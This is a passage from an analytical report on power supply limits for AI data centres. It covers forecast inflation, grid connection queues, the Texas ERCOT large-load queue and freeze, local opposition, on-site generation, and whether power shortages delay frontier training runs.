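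### Are the demand forecasts inflated?

Forecasts of total demand draw partly on announced projects, and developers announce many more data centres than they build. A company may ask several utilities for power for one project, or announce a site before it has found money or customers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that data centres over 100 MW announced in 2025 would need twice as much power as those announced in 2024. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, expected companies to build half of the proposals, and half of those to reach their planned power, so that about 25% of the planned power would be in use.

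That 25% counts only the sites that reach full power. The other completed sites would also use some power, so the true share on Uptime's assumptions should be somewhat higher. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that planned capacity kept growing at a record pace in the first half of 2026.

The IEA also expects less growth than the trend lines suggest. It forecasts that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. Tripling Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 gives 90 GW for the whole world, less than Ostrovsky projects for the United States alone. The comparison is rough because the IEA forecasts energy use rather than capacity, but differences in method probably don't explain the whole gap.

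Such doubts have a precedent in the data-centre forecasts of the 2010s, which Masanet, Koomey and colleagues showed in 2020 to have been far too high. Koomey and Masanet now write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour. Some forecasts may already have affected prices. According to Ostrovsky, wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, and some industry observers blamed the grid operator's flawed forecasts more than data centres' electricity use.

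Low forecasts have also gone wrong. EPRI compared several ways of projecting American AI capacity in 2030, with results ranging from 30 GW, if investment in AI data centres grew 5% a year, to 70 GW, if chip production grew as fast as manufacturers could manage. The 5% came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which expected annual investment to rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. The IEA reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to spend 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Although some of that spending is not on AI data centres, it makes the 30 GW case look far too low.

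Doubts about speculative projects apply more to the 100 GW than to the largest run. Uptime Institute expects companies to build only half of the proposals it counts, whereas Epoch AI ranks a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. Plans for these sites still change in both directions. In August 2025 EPRI noted that Microsoft had paused the later phases of its Wisconsin campus and might have cancelled them, but that campus is now the largest site on Epoch AI's list for 2028.

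## What holds up the supply of power to AI data centres?

Planned data centres in the United States may open late because getting electricity can take longer than putting up the buildings. Developers typically ask for power to be supplied within two years, but the power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from connection request to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

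### How a large site gets connected

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility. The utility and the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities, simulate how electricity would flow if the new site ran at a time of peak demand. They also simulate breakdowns, such as the failure of a transformer (which lowers the high voltage of long-distance lines) followed by the loss of a line or a power station. If any part of the network would overload, the utility has to upgrade it before the site can take full power. The upgrade might be a larger transformer, a new substation or a new transmission line.

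The grid operator then quotes a price for the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. Power plants go through nearly the same process, which has become much slower. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, a Works in Progress essay by the power-market analyst Chris Gillett. For agreements signed in 2023, the median developer had waited 34 months to sign, and the utility could start the upgrades only after that.

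Projects that are never built cause much of the delay. Developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000. Engineers study each project on the assumption that those ahead of it in the queue will be built and pay for their upgrades, so when one drops out, they may have to redo the later studies. In one extreme case, a new study raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

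Equipment also takes time to arrive. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's electricity, asks some developers to attest to their arrangements for equipment with delivery times of 18 months or more, and may then ask to see the purchase orders (ERCOT, 2026).

Gas turbines for new power plants are in short supply. Data centres have driven up turbine prices, and Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that buyers can expect turbines to become scarcer and more expensive over the next five years. Texas created a fund of up to $9 billion in cheap loans and grants for new gas plants. By November 2025 developers had withdrawn at least eight projects, about 35% of the capacity first proposed, mainly because of delays, including delays in getting permits and equipment.

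Other plants in the programme did get their loans. The loan for a 1,350 MW plant in West Texas was signed in October 2025, and the plant should start in 2029 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan To 1,350 MW West Texas*, 2025). The loan for a 455 MW plant at an existing power station in Houston was signed a month later, and that plant should start in 2028 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan To 455 MW Natural Gas*, 2025).

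Ryan McEntush, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that fully connecting a large data centre can take 5 to 10 years. The firm invests in AI companies, which want quicker approvals, but the estimate is consistent with the wait for power plants.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| What data-centre developers typically ask for | 2 years |
| Equipment that ERCOT treats as slow to arrive | 18 months or more |
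| Power plant, from request to signed connection agreement | 34 months (median, 2023) |
| Power plant, from request to commercial operation | 5 years (median, 2025) |
| New Texas gas plant, from state loan to first power | 2 to 4 years |
| Large data centre, from request to full connection | 5 to 10 years (McEntush's estimate) |

Some of these steps overlap, because a developer can order equipment while engineers are still studying the site. Utilities can also connect a site in phases, so that it can start running on part of its power.

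Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities "got out of practice" at building during about 25 years of little growth in demand. Large expansions in the 1980s and 1990s had left them with spare capacity, which new customers have now largely used up.

### Texas and its 474 GW of requests

Developers in Texas have made more requests for power than the state's grid operator, ERCOT, could study. ERCOT keeps a list of *large loads*, customers asking for 75 MW or more. The list totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media. By June 2026 it had reached about 474 GW, around 90% of it for data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive. The highest demand Texas generators have ever had to meet is less than a fifth of that total.

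Developers will never build most of these projects. ERCOT's breakdown for April, when the total was 445.8 GW, shows how few had got far:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 |
| ERCOT's planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on but not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

The first row covers projects that have not yet sent ERCOT enough information to begin a review, and any power that ERCOT studied but did not approve (ERCOT, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026). Only 1.3% of the total was running.

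Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, which encourages speculative requests. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, a developer pays $100,000 for the study and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, according to McEntush. The deposit for a 1 GW site is therefore $50 million. A project that falls two years behind can lose its place in the queue, but the developer forfeits only a fifth of the deposit, or $10 million for a 1 GW site, plus whatever the utility has already spent. By comparison, OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion.

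ERCOT used to study each large site separately, under rules designed for 40 to 50 sites at a time. It received 225 new requests in 2025, according to *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections* by Lloyd Gosselink, a Texas law firm. Engineers could hardly judge whether the lines in an area could take another data centre while developers kept proposing more nearby (KEDT, *ERCOT votes to streamline process for data centers*, 2026).

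On 18 June 2026 the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, approved a new method under which ERCOT will study all qualifying large sites as one group, called Batch Zero, and divide the available capacity among them for each year from 2028 to 2032. The study results are due by 9 April 2027. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), applications for the next group should open in summer 2027, and a statewide transmission plan should follow that autumn. A developer who missed Batch Zero therefore loses at least a year.

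Even before the study began, ERCOT was reviewing $22.5 billion of proposed transmission improvements, according to ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026).

In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests. It put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier, for sites already studied well enough to connect, and 158 projects (127.9 GW) in a tier that needs more study. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW), according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Many news reports put the queue at 1,800 projects, but the categories in Vegas's July presentation add up to 688.

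The top tier still equals about three-quarters of the state's record demand and about two-thirds of what Ostrovsky projects for all American AI data centres in 2030, although some of its sites are unrelated to AI. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

### The freeze on new connections

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any of them could move forward. Projects had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water supply, power use, and steps to limit noise and other effects on neighbours, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier state survey about water and power, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits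 pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study the same day and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. It continued to connect factories, other large customers, and data centres between 25 and 75 MW. The order did not apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to sites that generate all their own power. Gibson Dunn pointed out to clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was not a moratorium on data-centre development.

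The freeze held up real projects as well as speculative ones. ERCOT counted 17 sites that had finished every other step and were waiting only for permission to switch on in 2026. Together they would draw 6.6 GW after growing to full size over five years.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed its normal reviews in mid-November, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. The National Law Review found no order lifting the pause on grid connections as of 28 November, although some reports concluded that the whole freeze was over. A developer could therefore get a permit to build and still have no date for receiving power.

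ERCOT told the commission on 3 December that 95% of projects had answered the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six were willing to publish their answers. ERCOT is due to report by 10 December, and the commission will discuss the findings a week later. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Abbott on 3 November, has promised a moratorium on data centres from January until legislators pass stricter laws.

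### Why residents object

Data centres also became an election issue outside Texas. Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (2026) reports that in the same November elections, voters across the country rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes tend to be held where people are already angry about data centres, so a University of Pennsylvania survey that Arshad cites is a better guide to national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. New York already has a statewide moratorium, according to Jacobs. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Texas legislators have proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and making their agreements with towns public.

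Residents often object that data centres raise their electricity bills. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so if suppliers passed on the whole increase, bills there would rise by about 5% to 10%. Feng and You also found that across four grids, data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth had caused.

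Ostrovsky, however, cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study in which states with faster-growing electricity use tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centres, often saw smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A large new customer can lower everyone's bill if the grid has spare capacity, because it helps pay for existing lines. If the utility has to build new lines, other customers may pay for part of them. The state averages cover years when many grids still had spare capacity, so they are weak evidence about future prices.

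Texas regulators are trying to make data centres pay more. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which a large customer would pay the full cost of its connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the power it had reserved. The public can comment until 14 December.

Residents also complain about noise, bright lights and water use, and Texas is prone to drought. Abigail Lindsey, who lives outside New Braunfels, told Inside Climate News that a data centre planned across the street would "completely destroy our way of life" (*Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*). The developers want to build a 1,200 MW gas plant next to the data centre.

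Air pollution is the best-documented local harm from such plants. Ostrovsky reports an analysis for TIME magazine in which University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed gas turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. The timing suggests that they were responsible, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other sources such as traffic. Data centres that use grid power or are far from towns expose fewer neighbours to this pollution.

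### Generating power on site

xAI used its own turbines because the grid could not supply it quickly enough. When Colossus opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade, and planned to keep them as emergency backup once the grid could serve the site. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by this route, against the five years that a typical power plant spends getting connected.

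Many developers now want to do the same. According to McEntush, the research firm SemiAnalysis is tracking 75 GW of equipment orders for on-site power. In late November 2026, Texas regulators cleared a gas plant of up to 2,582 MW for a data-centre campus near Abilene that will serve Oracle and OpenAI (Archer, *Texas Regulators Clear 2,582-MW Gas Plant to Power Abilene's Massive AI Campus*). The campus will have 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Some of the plant's remaining capacity would go to cooling and other overhead, and a site with no grid connection also needs spare turbines in case some fail.

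The new West Texas plant will cost $1.88 billion and the new Houston plant up to $617 million, or about $1,400 per kilowatt of capacity each. Works in Progress puts a combined-cycle gas plant, an efficient type that also uses the turbines' waste heat, at about $2,500 per kilowatt. At these prices, building enough capacity to supply the 1.2 GW that the Abilene Stargate campus needs would cost $1.7 billion to $3 billion, not counting gas. That is about 4% to 8% of the cost of the $40 billion campus.

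McEntush writes that power from on-site plants almost always costs more than grid power, and that every such site he knows of is meant to join the grid as soon as it can. Developers also need air permits, and turbines are in short supply. Chevron, which plans a gas plant for a Microsoft campus in West Texas, has said that the state's permit freeze could delay its final investment decision into 2027.

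### Solar panels and batteries

A solar farm cannot run a data centre by itself, because a training run needs steady power day and night. Batteries can cover the gap for only a few hours. Works in Progress cites a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate of $1,300 per kilowatt for a four-hour battery, or about $325 per kilowatt-hour of storage. Keeping a data centre running through 14 hours of darkness would take 14 kWh of storage per kilowatt, which would cost about $4,550 at that price. That is roughly two to three times the price of a gas plant, and it doesn't include the panels or any reserve for cloudy days.

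Solar power and batteries made up about 72% of the generating and storage capacity waiting to join the Texas grid in June 2026. They are more useful when many customers share them. A data centre connected to the grid can use solar power without storing enough to last the night, because other power stations can supply it then, but it has to wait for the connection.

### Building beside an existing power plant

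A developer can avoid some of the wait by building next to a power plant and taking electricity before it reaches the grid. Amazon did this with its campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner, Talen, asked federal regulators to let it send the campus more power directly, but they refused. Other utilities had argued that Amazon would avoid grid fees and leave everyone else to pay for the lines. Talen and Amazon changed the deal, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer, according to McEntush.

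The arrangement also takes power away from other customers. In May 2026 the Texas commission approved a 760 MW data centre beside a gas plant, on condition that the data centre can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. The condition comes from a 2025 state law and, according to Vegas's presentation, applies only to plants that existed before September 2025. A developer who pays for a new plant beside its data centre adds to the supply and would not face this restriction.

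### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, such as a very hot afternoon. Much of the grid is idle for the rest of the year. According to Works in Progress, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data centre that stayed off the grid during the peaks could use this spare capacity without new power stations.

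Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free up 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44 hours, and each interruption would last a few hours at most. The 76 GW is about three-quarters of Ostrovsky's 100 GW projection for 2030.

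The lost computing time would cost little. Grok 4's $490 million training run would have lost about $1.2 million of chip time if its chips had stood idle for 0.25% of the run. A developer who didn't want to stop at all could cover the interruptions with four-hour batteries, for about $1.3 billion per gigawatt.

There are several reasons why data centres don't already do this:

- The 76 GW is a total for a region covering most of the country. It doesn't tell a developer whether the lines to a particular site can carry more power.
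- The chips in a training run work in step, so an operator has to slow or pause the whole run on request.
- A data centre that disconnects abruptly can destabilise the grid. McEntush writes that under some conditions ERCOT can lose only about 3.2 GW of demand at once before problems start, so large sites would have to reduce their demand in a coordinated way.
- Grid operators have only begun to offer customers a quicker connection in return for flexibility.

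Batch Zero includes such an option for large customers who let ERCOT reduce their supply when local lines are full. In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six other grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, including those on flexible service. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), all six have proposed changes, and the proposals differ by region on when an operator could cut a customer's supply and who would pay for upgrades.

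Some measures to protect household bills could make flexible power use less attractive to data centres. Texas has divided the cost of transmission lines among large customers according to how much power they draw during the summer peaks, so a data centre that cuts its demand on the hottest afternoons avoids much of its share. In July regulators proposed using all 12 monthly peaks and charging large customers as if they were running at full capacity. That would shift costs from other customers to data centres, but it would also remove a reward for cutting demand when the grid is under most strain.

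### Is power the main bottleneck?

Many people in the industry see power as a limit on data centres. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and reports Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying that his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that access to power is probably the leading bottleneck for American data centres, or at least among the top five. She expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers hope for.

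Demand forecasts have also risen. In 2025 NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than it had projected a year earlier. According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden calculates that data centres' power has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity by 2%. To keep growing at that pace without taking a larger share of the grid, data centres would have to find about 110 GW elsewhere by 2030, which Howden thinks unlikely.

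The comparison of growth rates is less alarming than it looks because data centres started from a very small base. They took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, and that share can rise. NERC's forecast has the same problem that Texas has, because utilities cannot tell which requested data centres will be built.

Four researchers at Epoch AI disagreed with the usual view in a December 2025 essay subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky, writing for the same group, argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even from expensive sources such as on-site turbines.

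If half of the $40 billion for the Abilene campus goes on chips, leaving them idle for a year would cost $5.6 billion, at the 28% annual loss in value that Cottier and colleagues estimated. The campus would use at most 10.5 TWh a year, so doubling an electricity price of 12 cents per kWh would add at most $1.3 billion. A developer who had already bought the chips would be much better off paying double for power than waiting.

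Developers have reason to order many turbines, but manufacturers may not be able to supply them all. During a shortage, a developer can outbid a rival for a turbine without adding to the total. High prices should persuade manufacturers to make more, but that takes time, and Latitude Media's report suggests that the shortage could last until about 2030. xAI added 140 MW in 122 days, which shows that one company can move very quickly, but a 10 GW training run would need about 70 times as much power while other developers also want turbines.

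Some of the disagreement is about what "bottleneck" means. Burke and Gramlich mean delay. Gramlich expects customers to wait years for full service or accept interruptions, not widespread blackouts. Epoch AI's argument still holds if there are delays, as long as developers can pay to shorten them. Works in Progress calls power the main constraint but says America has enough electricity and has trouble getting it to the right place. On that view, faster studies and more flexible connections would free up a lot of capacity before anyone built a new power station.

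The people who call power the main limit often have a commercial interest in saying so. AI companies want quicker permits and connections, and Huang's company sells more chips when data centres open sooner. They may still be right, and the figures for waiting times come from Berkeley Lab and ERCOT, not from the companies. Epoch AI's case is stronger for a few rich developers than for the whole industry, because they can outbid others for turbines and sites. Those developers would also carry out the largest training runs. Money is less help against a moratorium, such as the one that has affected 17 finished sites in Texas.

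## Is a power shortage a different kind of limit from an energy bill or a carbon footprint?

When Texas froze new grid connections, 17 sites were waiting only for permission to switch on. No company training a model in 2020 had that problem, and a developer can't solve it by paying a higher electricity bill. A developer who wants to train a larger model can run into three kinds of limit:

- **A price.** The developer can go further by paying more, and stops when the model is no longer worth the money.
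- **A harm to others.** The run damages people who have no say in it. The developer stops only if it chooses to, or if someone with authority makes it stop.
- **A quantity.** Nobody can supply something the run needs by the date the developer wants it, whatever the developer offers.

A quantity limit always has a date attached, because utilities and manufacturers could supply almost any amount of power if they had long enough.

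### Sorting the arguments

The researchers did not classify their own arguments this way, so the placings below are an interpretation.

| Argument | Kind of limit | What it would take to stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), on academics who cannot afford to take part | Price | A budget smaller than the cost of the run |
| The same two groups, and Bender and colleagues (2021), on emissions | Harm | Developers, reviewers or lawmakers who act on it |
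| Pesenti (2019) | Price | A nine-figure bill |
| Thompson and colleagues (2020 and 2021) | Mostly price | A bill that no company will pay |
| Wiesner and colleagues (2025) | Harm | A legal cap or a heavy tax |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, on power in 2030 | Quantity | Too little power at the available sites by the planned date |
| Residents' objections to data centres | Harm, which can become quantity | A refused permit |

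Thompson and colleagues are the hardest to classify because they called the money, the hardware and the carbon emissions all prohibitive, which covers all three kinds of limit. But their forecast depended on what companies would refuse to pay, and they did not ask how many chips or how much power anyone could supply.

In the studies from 2019 to 2021, Lacoste and colleagues came closest to arguing that quantity was the limit. They warned that clean sites would fill up, but did not suggest that this would hold back training.

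An energy bill could still become a limit. In *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI and renewable energy, the developer's choice of how capable an AI model to build depends more and more on the price of energy if energy needs rise faster with capability than buyers' willingness to pay does. This has not happened so far, because energy has remained a small part of the cost of a run.

### Has anyone compared the two debates?

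Few researchers have compared the environmental arguments of 2019 to 2021 with the forecasts of a power shortage. Wiesner and colleagues come closest. They contrast the 2010s, when data centres' electricity use stayed flat, with today, when companies plan in gigawatts and build within months. They see a growing mismatch between spending on computing and spending on the grids and clean power stations needed to support it. But they treat the mismatch as a danger to the grid and to the companies' climate promises, and don't ask whether it will slow developers down.

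They propose a tax, which works through price, and a cap, which works through quantity. The cap could apply to data centres' total energy use, or give each person or institution a "compute budget". They argue that a cap works by definition, because total use cannot exceed it, whereas a tax has to be high enough. For a frontier training run, the tax would have to be very high, since doubling the cost of training Grok 4 would have taken a tax of about $3,200 a tonne.

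Two papers on energy systems make narrower comparisons. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) points out that better hardware has slowed the growth in data centres' electricity use but does not remove the need for ever larger power connections at particular places. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that, for AI in the continental United States, getting power soon matters more than getting it cheaply. Beyond these papers, the comparison has to rest on figures that researchers produced for other purposes.

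### The case for a difference in kind

A carbon footprint limits computing only if people agree that it matters and act on it. In 2019 few researchers even agreed that it mattered. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a check of 100 NeurIPS papers from that year, in which none reported carbon emissions, one reported energy use and 17 reported any measure of computation. An energy bill stops only developers who decide not to pay it. A fully loaded electrical transformer limits everyone connected to it, whether or not they agree that it should.

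Money does not always help, either. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a developer that has enough capital for its computers and its own energy equipment but can still wait years if its peak demand triggers long grid studies or requires new lines. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. It recommends that federal officials organise permitting policy around "speed-to-power", meaning how fast a site can get electricity for its chips.

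The power needed for training also grows much faster than grids can expand. According to Epoch AI, the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives the time from planning a data centre to connecting it as seven years in Virginia and five in Atlanta, and it can reach ten in established European hubs. If demand kept doubling every year, a developer that planned a data centre in Atlanta for today's frontier training runs would need 32 times as much power by the time it was connected.

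Whole regions may also run short of power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts a power shortage in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest American grid, stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand.

Training runs have also grown. GPT-3 fitted into a data centre that Microsoft was running anyway. For two decades, companies could also build where closed factories had left power lines behind, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh and a researcher from the AI Futures Project. Google put an early data centre across from a former aluminium plant. The essay argues that a 100 MW site can still run on a local grid's spare capacity, but that no local grid has 1 GW or 10 GW to spare.

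A 10 GW training run would use more than a tenth of Texas's record electricity demand, or about a third of New York State's peak. According to Epoch AI, the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so one corridor alone could not deliver enough power to a single site.

### The case for a difference of degree

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) makes the opposing case. It estimates that the chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so power would still cost much less than the chips even if its price tripled. It forecasts that power problems will delay construction by months rather than years.

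Paying more can get power sooner. Small gas turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50% more than an efficient combined-cycle plant, but they can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large combined-cycle plant.

Higher prices could also persuade manufacturers to expand. Dwarkesh estimates that the three largest turbine makers together expect to earn about $100 billion over five years for about 100 GW of turbines, and that they invest about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid twice the price, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Generating equipment is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so doubling its price would raise the total by only about 7%.

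Turbine supply is tighter than these prices suggest. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, by Epoch AI's count. But if American customers got a share of the turbines equal to their 20% to 40% share of the makers' revenue, they would receive 40 to 80 GW, and utilities and factories would want some of that. Epoch AI assumes that AI in the United States will need 100 GW, so the rest would have to come from solar farms, flexible demand or turbine orders bought from other customers.

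Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious. In the early 2000s they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed and almost bankrupted them, and a new factory takes decades to pay for itself.

According to Epoch AI, a developer can also spread its power demand across smaller linked sites, and utilities may prefer such customers. If a company that has reserved several gigawatts goes bankrupt, the utility is left with lines that nobody needs, whereas a smaller customer is easier to replace.

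A queue for power delays a training run but doesn't limit its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, concludes that efforts to add power are probably enough for runs of about 10 GW, so energy will probably not stop computation from scaling before the end of the decade.

Like the forecast by Thompson and colleagues, the power forecasts extend a trend and work out what it would require, assuming that something else stays fixed. Thompson and colleagues assumed a fixed relation between computation and accuracy. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the power supply would grow at the rate that utilities and analysts then forecast.

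The long stagnation of American electricity supply is weak evidence that utilities cannot build quickly. Demand was flat over the same decades and inflation-adjusted electricity prices barely moved, so utilities had little reason to expand.

### How far behind would a two-year delay put developers?

A simple model shows what a queue does to the largest run. It makes four assumptions:

- The largest run would draw 1 GW in year 0 and twice as much each year after that, if nothing held it back.
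- Spare capacity runs out in year 0, and new supply arrives two years after someone orders it.
- The largest run always gets the same share of the supply.
- Developers do not lengthen their runs, link more sites or outbid other customers.

The result depends on whether developers order power when they need it or two years ahead.

| Year | Trend (GW) | Power ordered only when needed (GW) | Power ordered two years ahead, from year 0 (GW) |
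|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 32 |

If developers order only what they need at the time, the largest run stays at 1 GW for two years. It then doubles every year again, but stays two years behind the trend, at a quarter of its level, for as long as the doubling lasts. If developers start ordering two years ahead, the largest run still falls behind, to almost a quarter of the trend just before year 2, but then catches up completely.

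Developers who plan ahead but underestimate growth end up in between. The general rule is:

*trend ÷ supply = (actual yearly growth ÷ growth planned for) ^ years of waiting*

If developers plan for 50% growth a year and demand doubles each year, then after a two-year wait for power, demand is (2 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 1.8 times the supply, and the training run is about ten months behind the trend. With a five-year wait, the same mistake gives a factor of 4.2. In an example from Dwarkesh that follows the same rule, companies plan for data-centre spending to grow 30% a year for five years but turn out to want 40%. They will need about 66 GW of new capacity in 2030 but will have planned for about 46 GW, a gap of 20 GW.

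Developers plan ahead, though perhaps not far enough. If the unfinished sites due in 2028 are a fair guide, the largest will be about ten months behind Epoch AI's trend.

A delay in power sets developers back by less than the length of the delay. If computation grows fourfold a year and power only doubles, the other factor of two must come from better chips and longer runs, and developers still get the better chips while they wait for power. After a two-year delay, a training run has a quarter of the power it would otherwise have had, and so does a quarter of the computation. Since computation grows fourfold in a year, developers are one year behind. They could avoid the loss once by spreading a 100-day run over 400 days, but the model would come out ten months later.

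Higher electricity or carbon prices would have delayed developers much less than a power shortage. Training budgets have been growing fast enough that a developer could have covered a carbon price of $100 a tonne by waiting about 12 days, and a doubled electricity price by waiting about a month.

A power shortage is therefore a different kind of limit only for a few years at a time, and only for developers who cannot outbid the others. Over a longer period, or for the richest companies, it is more like a high price for power. A one-year delay would leave the largest training run of 2030 at about a quarter of the size the trend predicts, which is a serious setback, but that run would still be far larger than any today.

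### How a harm becomes a shortage

Environmental objections had little force while they depended on researchers' goodwill, but they have much more when an official can refuse a permit because of them. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order that pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more. According to *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a note by the law firm Foley, the pause lasts until the state finishes studying the effects on the grid, water, air and local communities. Hochul has said that this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Environmental harm now acts as a quantity limit for developers in New York, because they cannot pay to get the permit sooner.

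New York had done something similar in 2022, when Hochul signed a two-year ban on some new cryptocurrency mines after campaigners argued that the mines burned large amounts of fossil fuel and worked against the state's carbon targets (WSKG News, *Hochul signs temporary cryptocurrency-mining moratorium*, 2022). Critics of large models had made a very similar argument a year or two earlier, but the campaigners took theirs to a legislature.

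In 2020, AI training used too little power to attract such rules. Caps on power demand were the most common data-centre measure on local ballots in November 2026, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that the limit was typically 25 MW. The Texas freeze applied at 75 MW and above. GPT-3 drew 3.6 MW and GPT-4 about 19 MW, so a data centre just big enough to train either one would have fallen below all these thresholds. A site for a 1 GW run would draw 40 times the usual local cap.

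Most of the harms that now lead to bans are local. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) quotes Hochul on utility bills, water and noise, and notes that she softened the state's greenhouse gas targets the same year because of rising energy costs. Denton, Texas, cited utility costs, environmental impacts and grid reliability when it approved a 90-day moratorium, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Amsterdam paused new data centres simply because its grid lacked the capacity, as *From Grid to Chip* reports.

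Carbon has therefore returned only as a small part of the case. Bender and colleagues wrote about flooding in the Maldives and Sudan, but the people there have no vote in Denton or Albany. Voters who live near a data centre object to what they can see, hear or find on their bills.

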